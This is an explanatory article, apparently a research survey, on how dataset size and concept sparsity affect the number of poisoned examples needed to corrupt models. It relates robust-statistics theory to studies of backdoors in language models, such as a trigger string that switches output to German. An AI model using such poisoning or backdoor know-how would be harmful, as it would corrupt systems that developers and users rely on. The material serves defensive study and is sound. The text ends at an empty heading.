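# How data scarcity changes vulnerability to training data poisoning

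## What data poisoning is and what makes data scarce

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training set, the examples from which it learns. These may be labelled photographs, emails sorted into spam and ordinary mail, or just text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples, so anyone who can change some of those examples can change how the model behaves, without access to the model or its code. The first known attack, in 2006, targeted software that learned to recognise computer worms, according to a taxonomy of attacks by the US standards agency, NIST (2025).

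The number of examples an attacker has to corrupt may depend on the clean data around them. But clean data can be scarce in more than one sense, and researchers measure the corrupted share in more than one way. Two studies can therefore seem to contradict each other only because they divided by different totals.

### Training data and who can reach it

Large models mostly learn in two stages. Pretraining fits the model to a huge general collection of data, much of it copied from the public web. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller and usually more specialised dataset, such as a few thousand exemplary answers to customers' questions. NIST describes the web data as large in quantity and low in quality, and the fine-tuning data as the reverse. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, for example, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained language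 models on up to 260 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while their fine-tuning experiments used between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples.

In work on image classifiers, "fine-tuning" often has a narrower meaning. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, uses it for the case where the part of the network that turns pictures into features stays fixed and only the classifier on top of it learns from the new data. Results from that setting may not hold for a language model when all of its weights are trained.

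Outsiders can get data into both pretraining and fine-tuning. Anyone can publish a web page that later ends up in a pretraining set. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, and an attacker could recruit or impersonate some of them, although Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the practicality of this route much less.

### Adding, replacing and removing examples

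Let N be the number of training examples, and let m, the poison count, be the number that an attacker has corrupted. The poison share is ε = m/N. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) call this ratio the "poison rate" in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*.

*Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) precisely defines several ways an attacker can corrupt a training set. Each attacker has a budget that limits how many examples they can add, remove or change. An adding attacker only inserts new examples, so the set grows, while a removing attacker only deletes existing ones. A replacing attacker swaps originals for arbitrary examples, which keeps the set the same size. Gao and colleagues consider replacing about as powerful as adding and removing combined. They also define a weaker attacker who can change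 an example's label, such as from "dog" to "cat", but not the picture itself.

Adding poisoned examples to a dataset usually gives nearly the same poison share as replacing clean examples with them. Adding 50 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones makes the dataset 4.8% poisoned (50/1,050), while replacing 50 of the clean ones makes it 5% poisoned. The difference grows as the number of poisoned examples approaches the number of clean ones. If a dataset has 200 clean examples on a subject, an attacker who adds 200 poisoned ones corrupts half of the training examples on that subject, while one who replaces the 200 corrupts all of them.

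If an attacker only removes examples, m is zero even though the dataset has changed. In *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks*, Barash, Farchi and colleagues (2021) made models misclassify one chosen test input only by deleting training examples. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time when the attacker knew the model and how it was trained. In effect, such an attack makes data scarcer where it matters for classifying the chosen input. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) include removals by defining attack size as insertions plus removals, so replacing one example counts as two. Fendley and colleagues found that nearly all the work on language models studies insertion or substitution rather than deletion.

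Because of these differences, a paper has to specify which attacker it assumes. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026), for example, assumes an attacker who can replace a limited number of examples but cannot insert or delete any. It also limits how far each corrupted example may move from its original. This second limit matters because the number of poisoned examples doesn't measure how strong each one is. Attackers who cannot change the labels typically need more poisoned examples, according to NIST. Optimising each example can greatly reduce the number needed.

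### What the attacker wants

The usual classification, which Cinà and colleagues and NIST share in substance, goes by the attacker's goal.

An indiscriminate attack lowers a model's overall performance. NIST's early example is a 2008 attack that made a spam filter flag so much legitimate mail as spam that the filter was no longer worth using.

A targeted attack changes a model's output on one chosen input or subject and leaves its other outputs alone. In *Nightshade* (2023), Shan, Ding and colleagues poisoned image generators so that a request for a dog produced a cat. Targets can range from a single test case, in what Gao and colleagues call "instance-targeted" attacks, to a group of similar inputs. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes the attacker's aim with two distributions of inputs, one on which the model should fail and one on which it should work as before.

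A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, the trigger. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, a language model switched from English to German when a particular string of characters appeared. Without the trigger it continued in English, so ordinary testing would have been unlikely to expose the backdoor.

For targeted attacks and backdoors the standard measure is the attack success rate, the percentage of test cases in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. Fendley and colleagues write it as an average. Score each of T test cases with a function F that equals 1 for success and 0 for failure, and

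attack success rate = (F₁ + F₂ + … + F_T) / T.

F can also take values in between for behaviours that come in degrees, such as rudeness. In the German example, the rate is the percentage of texts with the trigger in which the model changed language. That rate alone can overstate an attack's success, since a model that always wrote German would score 100%. Souly and colleagues therefore also measured how often the model stayed in English without the trigger and after a string that resembled it. An attack on a single input has only one test case per trained model, so a meaningful rate requires repeating the whole attack many times. Indiscriminate attacks are usually measured instead by the rise in the model's error on ordinary test data.

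### Three meanings of scarcity

The simplest kind of data scarcity is a small dataset (low N). A clinic that fine-tunes a model on 1,000 of its own records has scarce data in this sense, even if the model was pretrained on billions of words.

A very large dataset can still contain little on one subject. Shan and colleagues call this "concept sparsity" and measured it in LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned pictures that developers commonly use to train image generators. They treated every noun in the captions as a concept and found that more than 92% of concepts each appeared with less than 0.04% of the pictures. That limit is 240,000 pictures, which is small only relative to the whole dataset, but Shan and colleagues put the usual number for a single concept in the thousands.

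This second meaning needs its own measure, the local share, which is the poisoned fraction of only those training examples that bear on the subject or input under attack. If c clean examples and all m poisoned examples bear on it, the local share is m/(c + m).

The local share depends on which examples are counted as bearing on a subject. The word "neon", for example, appears in 0.024% of the LAION-Aesthetic captions, or 144,000 of them. If an attacker added 1,000 poisoned pictures of neon, the poison share would be 0.00017% and the local share 0.69%. But Shan and colleagues also counted pictures whose captions mention something close to neon in meaning, which raises the clean examples to 0.93% of the dataset, or about 5.6 million, and lowers the local share to 0.018%. For "anime", the two ways of counting give similar local shares, 0.61% and 0.46%. It is therefore fair to ask how any study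 that reports a local share decided which examples to count.

Finally, data can be too scarce for the difficulty of the task. A thousand photographs are ample for a model that has to tell day from night, but amount to only two per species for one that has to tell 500 species of beetle apart. One measure of this difficulty is n₀, the size of the smallest clean training set from which some learner gets a given prediction right with a fixed probability. Wang and colleagues, who write it as n, define it for each prediction rather than for a whole dataset. In their example, a model usually learns to read a handwritten 1 from fewer samples than it needs for 6, 8 or 9, which look more alike. They conjecture that predictions with a high n₀ also take less poison to corrupt. If so, an attacker can corrupt a model's predictions on some inputs more easily than on others, even though the model was trained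 on the same N examples for all of them.

### Why the measures disagree

Fifty poisoned examples make up 5% of a dataset of 1,000 examples and 0.05% of a dataset of 100,000. To keep the share at 5%, an attacker would need 5,000 poisoned examples in the larger dataset, a hundred times as many. However, the local share, meaning the poisoned fraction of the examples about the subject under attack, can be higher in the larger dataset if it has fewer clean examples on that subject. In the table, all the poisoned examples concern the subject under attack, and only the clean data varies.

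| Training set | N | Poison count | Clean examples on the subject | Poison share | Local share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, all on the subject | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 5% | 5% |
| Large, all on the subject | 100,000 | 50 | 99,950 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Large, with little on the subject | 100,000 | 50 | 200 | 0.05% | 20% |

The two large datasets are equally safe when measured by poison share, and a hundred times safer than the small one. All three are equally safe when measured by poison count. One of the large datasets is the least safe when measured by local share.

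Even the count of poisoned data depends on whether the unit is documents or tokens. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' pretraining data averaged 1,680 tokens each. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, notes that an attacker who was sure of getting one page into the training data could always make the page longer.

Which of these numbers governs an attack is an open question with three candidate answers.

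The share of the training data that is poisoned may determine whether an attack succeeds. This is the natural assumption for indiscriminate attacks, which have to shift the model's predictions on a good part of its inputs and so compete with all the clean data at once. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) frames the problem this way, asking how an attacker with 1% of the training data could cause a 10% increase in test error. Statisticians have long used shares too. Their breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from its clean value. The survey of poisoning research by Cinà and colleagues classes anything up to 10% of the training set as a small amount of poison, which in LAION-Aesthetic would be 60 million pictures.

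What matters may instead be the number of poisoned examples. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) proves, for a family of deliberately simple models, that a backdoor can succeed even as the poisoned fraction of the training set approaches zero, provided there are enough poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues similarly found in experiments that the number needed stayed nearly constant as the datasets grew. If they are right, percentages make large models seem safer than they are. A fixed percentage of a growing dataset soon amounts to more poisoned text than anyone is likely to produce, so the attack looks impractical even though fifty or five hundred documents might be enough.

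The remaining candidate is the local share. Shan and colleagues argue that an attacker targeting one concept only has to offset the clean examples of that concept and closely related ones, not the rest of the dataset. NIST likewise reports that attacks on a subpopulation require a number of poisoned examples proportional to the subpopulation's size. The local share is harder to apply to backdoors because it depends on which examples count as relevant. If only examples with the trigger count, and no clean example contains it, the local share is 100% from the first poisoned example onwards and can't explain any further differences in vulnerability. If all examples of the same kind count, with or without the trigger, the number of clean examples matters again.

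The three candidates imply different effects of adding clean data. Suppose that 50 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 are just enough for an attack, and that clean data then expands the dataset to 100,000. If success depends on the poisoned share of the whole dataset, the attacker now needs about 5,000 poisoned examples. If it depends on the count, 50 are still enough. If it depends on the local share, 50 are still enough when none of the new data concerns the targeted subject, but the attacker needs about 5,000 when the subject makes up the same proportion of the new data as of the old. An experiment that adds only clean examples on other subjects therefore cannot distinguish the count from the local share, because 50 poisoned examples would be enough under both.

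## Contamination models and breakdown points

The poisoned share has the oldest theory of the three candidates. Statisticians have studied since the 1960s how much bad data an estimate can tolerate, mostly in cases far simpler than a neural network, such as the average of a list of numbers. In these simple cases, they can work out exactly when the share determines the outcome.

### Huber's model and its variants

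In a 1964 paper the statistician Peter Huber proposed a model of a dataset with some bad data in it. Every data point comes independently from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the distribution that the statistician wants to learn about and Q can be any distribution at all. It is as if someone tossed a biased coin for each point, drew the point from P with probability 1 − ε, and drew it from Q otherwise. The statistician knows neither Q nor which points came from it.

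Here ε is a probability, so the actual poison share m/N equals it only on average. The difference hardly matters in a large dataset, but a small one can get several times its expected share of bad data by chance. With ε = 5% and 1,000 points, the expected number of bad points is 50, and the chance of getting more than 100 is less than one in a billion. With 20 points, the expected number is one, but the chance of getting three or more, which is at least 15% of the data, is 7.5%.

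One way to remove this luck is to cap the number of outliers at εN and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Bateni and Dalalyan (2019), in *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex*, compare this version with Huber's. They prove that an estimator's worst expected error under Huber's model is at most its worst expected error when outliers are capped at a share of 2ε, plus a term for the cases where chance produces more outliers than that. This term includes a factor of e^(−εN/3). For ε = 5%, the factor is about 0.72 with 20 points and 0.00000006 with 1,000, so the two models are close to interchangeable for large datasets but not for very small ones. They also show that if the quantity being estimated has no upper limit, every estimator's worst expected error under Huber's model is infinite, because there is always some chance that half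 the points are outliers.

Other contamination models allow stronger attackers than Huber's. In what Bateni and Dalalyan call oblivious contamination, the attacker may know P and can coordinate the bad points with one another, but has to choose them without seeing the clean data. In adversarial contamination, the most general of their models, the attacker sees all N clean points before deciding which to replace and with what. Under Huber's model the remaining clean points are still a fair sample from P, but an adversarial attacker can skew them by replacing the points that would have done most to keep the estimate accurate.

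Someone who publishes web pages in the hope that a developer will collect them is close to the oblivious attacker, since they cannot see or remove the rest of the dataset. A contractor with access to a fine-tuning dataset may be closer to the adversarial one. *How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?* (Hopkins and Li, 2019) lists malicious data poisoning among the situations this kind of theory describes. It uses Huber's model, which it calls a relatively weak form of corruption, because a limit on what estimators can achieve against a weak attacker also holds against a strong one. The choice of model sometimes makes little difference. For the mean of bell-curve data, Bateni and Dalalyan report that the best achievable errors under Huber's model and under adversarial contamination differ by at most a logarithmic factor.

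### The breakdown point

Hampel (1971), in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, published a definition of the breakdown point that he had first developed in his doctoral thesis. It applied to infinitely large samples. David Donoho and Huber introduced a version for finite samples in 1983, which is the one that matters for small datasets. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, state it in roughly the following way. Let T(X) be the estimate that some rule gives for a dataset X, and let X′ be any dataset that one can make from X by replacing at most m of its N points with arbitrary values. Then

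b(m) = the largest possible distance between T(X′) and T(X),

breakdown point = (the smallest m for which b(m) is infinite) / N.

An attacker can shift the mean of a dataset by any amount by changing a single point. To raise the mean of 11 numbers by a million, the attacker only has to raise one of them by 11 million. With 100,000 numbers, the attacker has to raise one of them by 100 billion.

The median, the middle value of the sorted data, is much harder to corrupt. For example, the median of the numbers from 1 to 11 is 6. If an attacker replaces five of them, six genuine numbers remain, and the median must lie between the smallest and largest of those six. If the attacker replaces six with numbers around a billion, the median is also around a billion. The median of 11 points therefore breaks down when six of them, or 55%, are replaced.

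A trimmed mean lies between the two. It discards a fixed percentage of the data at each end and averages the rest. According to the online textbook chapter *Robust estimators*, it tolerates as many replaced points as it discards at one end. With 10% trimming, a sample of 20 points loses two at each end. If an attacker replaces three points with huge values, one of them stays in the average, so the estimate breaks at three replaced points. With 1,000 points, the trimmed mean discards 100 at each end and breaks at 101.

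| Estimator | Points needed, N = 20 | Points needed, N = 1,000 | Points needed, N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 (5%) | 1 (0.1%) | 1 (0.001%) |
| Mean, trimmed 10% at each end | 3 (15%) | 101 (10.1%) | 10,001 (10.001%) |
| Median | 10 (50%) | 500 (50%) | 50,000 (50%) |

Some authors define the breakdown point by the largest number of bad points an estimator tolerates instead of the smallest number that breaks it. The MIT course notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) use this convention, which gives a breakdown point of 0 for the mean and 5/11, or 45%, for the median of 11 points. At N = 1,000, the two conventions differ by a tenth of a percentage point.

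The median and the trimmed mean break down when nearly the same share of points is corrupted, whatever the size of the dataset, though rounding slightly favours small ones. Small datasets are easier to poison in the sense that the number of points an attacker needs shrinks almost in proportion to the data. Going from 1,000 points to 20 cuts that number from 101 to 3 for the trimmed mean and from 500 to 10 for the median.

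If adding 10 to every data point always adds 10 to an estimator's result, and likewise for any other amount, its breakdown point can't exceed about half. Davies and Gather give an example in which three of six measurements are 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8, and the other three are the same numbers plus a large amount. Either trio could be the genuine one, so any estimate is far from the truth in at least one of the two cases. The limit doesn't apply to a rule that ignores the data and always returns zero. That rule has a breakdown point of 1, which is one reason a high breakdown point doesn't prove that an estimator is good.

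But an attacker needs only one point to break the mean at any dataset size, so the share needed falls towards zero as the dataset grows. Both the mean and the median minimise a sum of penalties for the distances between the estimate and the data points. The mean minimises squared distances, so a point pulls harder the further away it is, while the median minimises plain distances, so every point pulls equally hard. *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* (Huber, 1984) proves that the breakdown point is 1/2 for a family of estimators in which a point's pull never weakens with distance but has an upper limit. The shape of the penalty alone can therefore determine whether an attacker needs half of the data or a single point.

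The effect of poisoned points also depends on what values the data can take. One point can break the mean only if the attacker can make it as large as they like. If values are bounded, the share of poisoned points limits how far they can move the mean. In an election poll, one of Bateni and Dalalyan's examples, each respondent names one candidate and so can move any candidate's result by at most 1/N, where N is the number of respondents. Fifty liars among 1,000 respondents can shift a result by at most five percentage points, as can one liar among 20. For data of this kind, Bateni and Dalalyan prove that no estimator improves on the plain average by more than a constant factor.

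### Damage below the breakdown point

The breakdown point is where damage becomes unlimited, but an attacker may not need that much. The maximum bias, b(m) in the definition, is the most that m replaced points can shift the estimate. For the median of the numbers 1 to 11, the worst upward attack replaces the m smallest numbers with huge ones, which moves the median up one place per replacement. One replaced point can shift the median from 6 to 7, two can shift it to 8, and five can shift it to 11, while six can shift it without limit.

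This example also shows how much an attacker gains by replacing points instead of adding them. An attacker who can only add two huge numbers to the eleven raises the median to 7, because the middle of the new 13-entry list is its seventh entry.

In a very large sample, one can work out the maximum bias under Huber's model from a single equation. Suppose that the clean data follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and that the attacker puts all the contamination far out to the right. The median then sits at the value t at which the clean data to its left make up half of everything:

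(1 − ε)Φ(t) = 1/2,

where Φ(t) is the proportion of the bell curve to the left of t. Solving for t gives the following shifts.

| Contamination ε | Largest shift of the median, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.32 |
| 40% | 0.97 |
| 49% | 2.06 |

For the median, doubling a small amount of contamination roughly doubles the damage. The damage grows much faster as contamination nears 50%, and at 50% it has no limit. Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, explains that he introduced the breakdown point to indicate how far one can trust this proportionality. His rule of thumb is that it is very accurate up to about a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it. For the median, these limits are about 12.5% and somewhat over 25% contamination.

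N does not appear in the equation, so the damage to the median depends on the contaminated share, both below the breakdown point and at it, although a small sample adds random error. The table also shows how much the breakdown point leaves out, since a median with 49% contamination has not "broken" but may be two standard deviations off. In the lecture slides *Robust statistics*, Loh (2023) calls breakdown a very rough notion.

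*Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2017) defines a more flexible threshold, the δ-breakdown point. This is the smallest ε at which contamination can, with some fixed probability, change the estimate by more than a chosen amount δ. It still makes sense when the possible damage has an upper limit, as it usually does in machine learning.

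### Carrying breakdown over to trained models

It is tempting to apply all this directly to data poisoning. The argument would run as follows.

1. A trained model is an estimate. Training computes the model's weights from N examples, much as averaging computes a mean from N numbers.
2. There is a definite point at which such a model has broken down.
3. Training holds out until the poison reaches some fixed share of the examples, as the median and the trimmed mean do.
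4. An attacker has to bring about that breakdown.

If these premises held, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs would grow in proportion to the size of the dataset. The comparison between training and estimation is sound enough, although training also involves chance, so two runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models. The other premises are weaker.

The usual definition of a breakdown point does not suit classifiers well. A classifier's error rate cannot exceed 100%, so no attack can cause infinite damage, and the definition gives every classifier a breakdown point of 1, a result given in the MIT notes for any estimate with a limited range. The model's weights have no such limit, but applying the definition to them misses attacks that shrink them to zero. This can happen in logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each input by a weight, adds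 up the results and converts the sum into a probability. *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in the Logistic Regression* (Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck, 2002) proved that severe outliers never drive the weights to infinity but instead drive them to zero, at which point the classifier ignores its inputs. *Breakdown point of penalized logistic regression* (Dong and Guo, 2020) found that the weights also stay bounded when training includes a penalty on large weights. Dong and Guo therefore use separate breakdown points for explosion, where the weights grow without limit, and collapse, where they shrink to zero. The first is 1, and they prove an upper limit on the second.

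Zhao, Yu and Liu (2018), in *Assessing Robustness of Classification Using an Angular Breakdown Point*, show that a classifier with finite weights can still perform badly. They drew 100 points from each of two overlapping classes, with centres two units apart, and replaced one point with an outlier about 240 units away on the wrong side. The best possible boundary between these classes misclassifies about 16% of cases. With the outlier in the training data, logistic regression and two other standard methods misclassified about 45%, little better than guessing. All the weights stayed finite, so the usual definition does not count this as breakdown.

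Zhao and colleagues propose measuring the direction of the boundary instead. Their angular breakdown point is the smallest share of outliers that can turn the fitted weights at least 90 degrees away from the right direction. They show that if the loss (the penalty for a wrong answer) can grow without limit, almost any boundary has a lower total loss than one that leaves a sufficiently distant outlier deep on the wrong side. In the worst case, a single outlier can turn the weights by 90 degrees, however many clean points there are.

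One can still define a threshold by choosing a level of damage in advance, as Chen and colleagues do. A developer might reasonably ask what share of poison can lower accuracy by ten percentage points, but the answer depends on the level chosen, and the definition doesn't guarantee that the share is the same for small and large datasets. Davies and Gather are sceptical of such extensions. They argue that comparing breakdown points is useful only for estimators that move along with the data in the way described above, and that attempts to take the concept further have not been generally accepted. Hampel disagrees. He never made that condition part of his definition and thinks that different problems need different versions of it. But even on his view, someone has to work out the right version for trained models and then show that it gives a fixed share, an assumption the argument depends on.

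The third premise, that training withstands poisoning up to a fixed share of the data, is doubtful for neural networks. Developers usually train them by minimising the average of a loss over all the training examples. For classifiers and language models, this loss is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct output, and it has no upper limit. Logistic regression, one of the methods that failed in Zhao and colleagues' example, uses the same loss. Unlike a trimmed mean, this procedure does not discard extreme examples, so there is no general reason to expect a network to withstand poisoning until the poison reaches 10% or 50% of the data.

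Limits on the data restrict what one bad example can do to a network, as they did in the election poll. An attacker can't place a photograph 240 standard deviations away from all the others, because pixels have a limited range of brightness, and a poisoned text has to consist of the same tokens as any other text. That makes it plausible that attacks on a model's overall accuracy depend on the poisoned share, even though the loss isn't robust. The analogy with the poll is loose, however, because a network does far more with its data than average them. Zhao and colleagues' proofs cover linear classifiers and the related kernel methods, not neural networks. For networks, only experiments can establish whether a threshold exists and how it changes with N.

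The argument's last premise is its weakest, because breakdown is a general failure and many attackers don't want one. Changing a model's answer to one of 10,000 test questions moves its accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. A proof that 5% poison cannot lower accuracy by more than two percentage points would not rule out that attack, or a backdoor that never shows up in ordinary testing. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* proves that a backdoor can succeed even as the poisoned share of the training data approaches zero. This doesn't contradict the theory of breakdown, because they concern different kinds of damage.

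One could instead treat a single output as the estimate and ask how many examples an attacker must corrupt to change it. Suppose a classifier labels each input by a majority vote among the 11 training examples most similar to it. If the two possible labels are 0 and 1, the majority label is the median of the eleven, so the vote is as robust as an estimator can be. The attacker has to corrupt six neighbours when all eleven are clean and agree, but only two when they are split seven to four. These numbers are the same whether the whole dataset has 1,000 examples or 100,000, because the breakdown point is a share of the eleven voters. The number of examples needed would increase with the dataset only if the developer also let more examples vote. If the nearest 1% of the data voted, the attacker would need 6 poisoned neighbours to overturn a unanimous vote at N = 1,100 and 501 at N = 100,000.

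## Sampling error and contamination error in small samples

An estimate from a limited sample usually has some random error even if all the data are genuine. For example, the median of 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve typically misses the true centre by about an eighth of a standard deviation. Poisoned data add further error. Random error can hide the effect of a few poisoned points in a small dataset, but it nearly vanishes in a large one, where even a small share of poison can account for most of the error.

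### The larger of two errors

Chen and colleagues worked out how the two errors combine under Huber's model when the task is to estimate the mean of bell-curve data. Each data point has d coordinates (one for a list of numbers, two for positions on a map), each with a standard deviation of 1. The error is the distance between the estimated mean and the true one. They prove that the best achievable squared error is of the order of

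d/N or ε², whichever is larger.

"Best achievable" refers to the estimator with the smallest worst-case error across all possible true means and all data the attacker could add. "Of the order of" means up to a constant factor.

The first term is sampling error. The average of N genuine numbers has an expected squared error of 1/N, so d coordinates together contribute d/N. The second term comes from the poison and doesn't contain N, so collecting more data with the same poisoned share doesn't reduce it.

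No estimator can avoid the second term. If two bell curves have centres 0.28 standard deviations apart and 10% of the data is poison, the attacker can use the poison to fill in the region where the other curve is higher. Both contaminated distributions then look the same, and nobody can tell from the data which centre is the true one, even with a billion points. The safest guess is halfway between them, which is off by 0.14 standard deviations in either case. That is also the furthest that 10% contamination can shift the median, so in one dimension no estimator does better than the median against this kind of ambiguity. Halving a small ε roughly halves the gap that the attacker can hide, which is why the squared error contains ε².

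*A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) shows that the same rule holds for many distributions besides the normal. When error is the distance between the estimated and true distributions, the lowest achievable squared error is generally the larger of ε² and the lowest squared error achievable with clean data.

### When poison outweighs noise

The two terms are equal when ε² = d/N. Since ε = m/N, this gives

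m = √(dN).

Sampling error is larger than contamination error until the number of poisoned points passes a threshold. When estimating a single number (d = 1) from a sample of N points, that threshold is √N, which is 10 points out of 100 (10%) but 1,000 out of a million (0.1%).

The proof does not specify the constants, but they can be calculated for the median. The median's sampling error has a standard deviation of about 1.25/√N, and a small share ε of poison can shift the median by about 1.25ε. The constants cancel, so the two are equal when the number of poisoned points, m, is √N. The last column of the table gives the number of poisoned points that can shift the median by a tenth of a standard deviation, ignoring sampling error.

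| N | Typical sampling error of the median | Poison count at the crossover | Poison count for a shift of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.125 | 10 (10%) | 8 (8%) |
| 10,000 | 0.0125 | 100 (1%) | 738 (7.4%) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00125 | 1,000 (0.1%) | about 73,800 (7.4%) |

With a hundred times as much data, an attacker needs ten times as many poisoned points for contamination error to exceed sampling error. The number of points needed grows with the dataset, even though their share of the data falls. For backdoors, by contrast, Souly and colleagues found that the number needed is nearly constant.

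However, a developer may care more about whether the estimate is accurate enough for its purpose than about whether poisoning causes more error than sampling. If they can accept an error of at most 0.1, an attacker needs to poison about 7.4% of the data to shift the estimate that far, whatever the size of the dataset. Two thousand poisoned points among a million shift the median by about 0.0025, which is more than the sampling error but far below the 0.1 limit.

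At N = 100, sampling error alone exceeds the 0.1 tolerance about 42% of the time, so an attacker may only need to make such an error more likely. The median of 100 clean points is more than 0.1 too high in about 21% of samples. If four of the points are poison placed far to the right, this rises to about 35%, even though four is well below the crossover and too few to shift the median by 0.1 without sampling error. Poison can therefore have an effect below the crossover.

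Small samples make such an attack harder to notice afterwards. Someone who knows roughly what the median should be has good reason to suspect something other than chance if they see a median of 0.15 from 10,000 points, but the same result from 100 points is unremarkable.

### More dimensions and harder problems

Higher-dimensional data has more sampling error, which raises the crossover. With N = 10,000, the crossover is 1,000 poisoned points (10%) when d = 100, compared with 100 for a single number. The contamination term stays at ε² because the number of points the attacker can poison doesn't depend on the number of coordinates.

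This is only true of a good estimator. Chen and colleagues prove that Tukey's median achieves the best rate if ε is below 1/5 and N is large enough compared with d. Tukey's median is the point with the highest score, where a point's score is the smallest number of data points that a flat surface through it can leave on one side. Taking the ordinary median of each coordinate separately is simpler but less robust, because a distant point can shift all d medians at once. The worst-case squared error of this coordinate-wise median is of order d/N or dε², whichever is larger, so poisoning adds more error than sampling noise once there are more than about √N poisoned points, whatever the dimension.

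If 500 of 10,000 points in 100 dimensions are poison, the squared error is of the order of 0.01 for Tukey's median, all of it sampling error, and 0.25 for the coordinate-by-coordinate median. Tukey's median has a practical drawback, though. Chen and colleagues use the same principle to estimate the spread of the data, and they describe those estimators as hard to compute in high dimensions and usable in practice up to about ten dimensions.

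The theorem gives little information about poisoning in very small samples. When d/N is above 1/25, meaning there are fewer than 25 examples per dimension, the crossover lies above 20% contamination, which is the limit of the guarantee for Tukey's median. Below that limit, sampling error dominates if constants are ignored. This is little reason to feel safe, because the estimate is poor even without poisoning.

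The crossover is higher for problems that are harder to learn from clean data. One example in Chen and colleagues' general theory is estimating the whole shape of a distribution instead of its mean. For a curve with one standard degree of smoothness (β = 1 in their notation), the clean-data squared error falls only as N^(−2/3), so the error from poisoning overtakes it at about N^(2/3) poisoned points, or 100 in a dataset of 1,000 and 10,000 in a dataset of a million.

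The same paper shows how poison can make data scarcer in effect. Suppose one has to decide which of two known distributions the genuine data came from. Let V be the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. The paper's test looks at the event for which this difference is greatest and checks which distribution better matches its frequency in the data. If V is more than 2ε, the chances of the two possible mistakes add up to at most

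4·exp(−N(V − 2ε)²/2).

For V = 0.2, about 220 clean examples reduce this bound to 5%. Reaching the same bound takes about 880 examples if 5% are poisoned and about 21,900 if 9% are. These sample sizes are sufficient rather than strictly necessary, but they suggest that a share of poison that a large dataset can tolerate may make a small one inconclusive.

### Data with extreme values

Bell curves produce very few extreme values, so outliers are comparatively easy to discount. *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (2019) gives the corresponding limits for other distributions and a stronger attacker, who sees the sample before corrupting it. The unavoidable error from contamination is of order √ε if the distribution is known only to have finite variance, and of order ε√log(1/ε) if extreme values are at least as rare as under a bell curve. At ε = 1%, these errors are 0.1 and about 0.02 standard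 deviations, ignoring constant factors. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) also distinguishes between these two classes of data.

The difference arises because real data can contain rare, important values. If 99% of the numbers in a dataset lie close to zero and 1% lie around 10, the true mean is about 0.1 if the 1% is genuine and about zero if it is poison. A statistician would be wrong to discard the extreme values in the first case and wrong to keep them in the second.

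The squared error from contamination is now of order ε = m/N, while the squared sampling error is still of order 1/N. Contamination error therefore exceeds sampling error once m passes some constant, so a handful of poisoned points may be enough in a dataset of any size. This is a worst case over all distributions with the same variance, and the worst distribution changes with ε, so a particular dataset can be much easier to protect. Still, the number of poisoned points needed can be independent of dataset size even for an ordinary average, without a backdoor or a neural network.

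### From averages to trained models

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) extend this line of reasoning to models that learn many quantities at once. Their theory concerns a model's general performance on clean data, not whether an attacker can trigger a chosen behaviour. For language models, they measure the damage as the relative increase in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) compared with a similar model trained without poison.

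They first prove that under fairly ordinary conditions the damage should grow as ε², so doubling the poison quadruples the damage. A simple example is a model consisting of one number, trained to minimise its average squared distance from the data. If the clean data average 0 and every poisoned example is 1, the trained value is ε, which raises the squared error on clean data by ε². More generally, a small amount of poison moves a model's weights by a distance proportional to ε. The clean model is at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero, so a small move raises the loss by an amount proportional to the square of the distance.

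The proof requires a smooth loss, a minimum around which the loss curves upwards in every direction, and a clean model that has reached that minimum. If the model stops short of the minimum, the gradient is nonzero and a term proportional to ε appears. But as long as everything is smooth, only whole-number powers of ε are possible.

Heavy-tailed data can produce other powers of ε. Suppose the chance that an example's size exceeds t is t^(−q). For q = 2, one example in 100 is larger than 10, and for q = 4 only one in 10,000 is. The learner limits the influence of each example to some cap τ. Lowering the cap reduces the poison's influence but also discards information from the rare large examples. The best cap balances these two effects and rises as ε falls, which makes fractional powers possible.

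### Scarce and ample data

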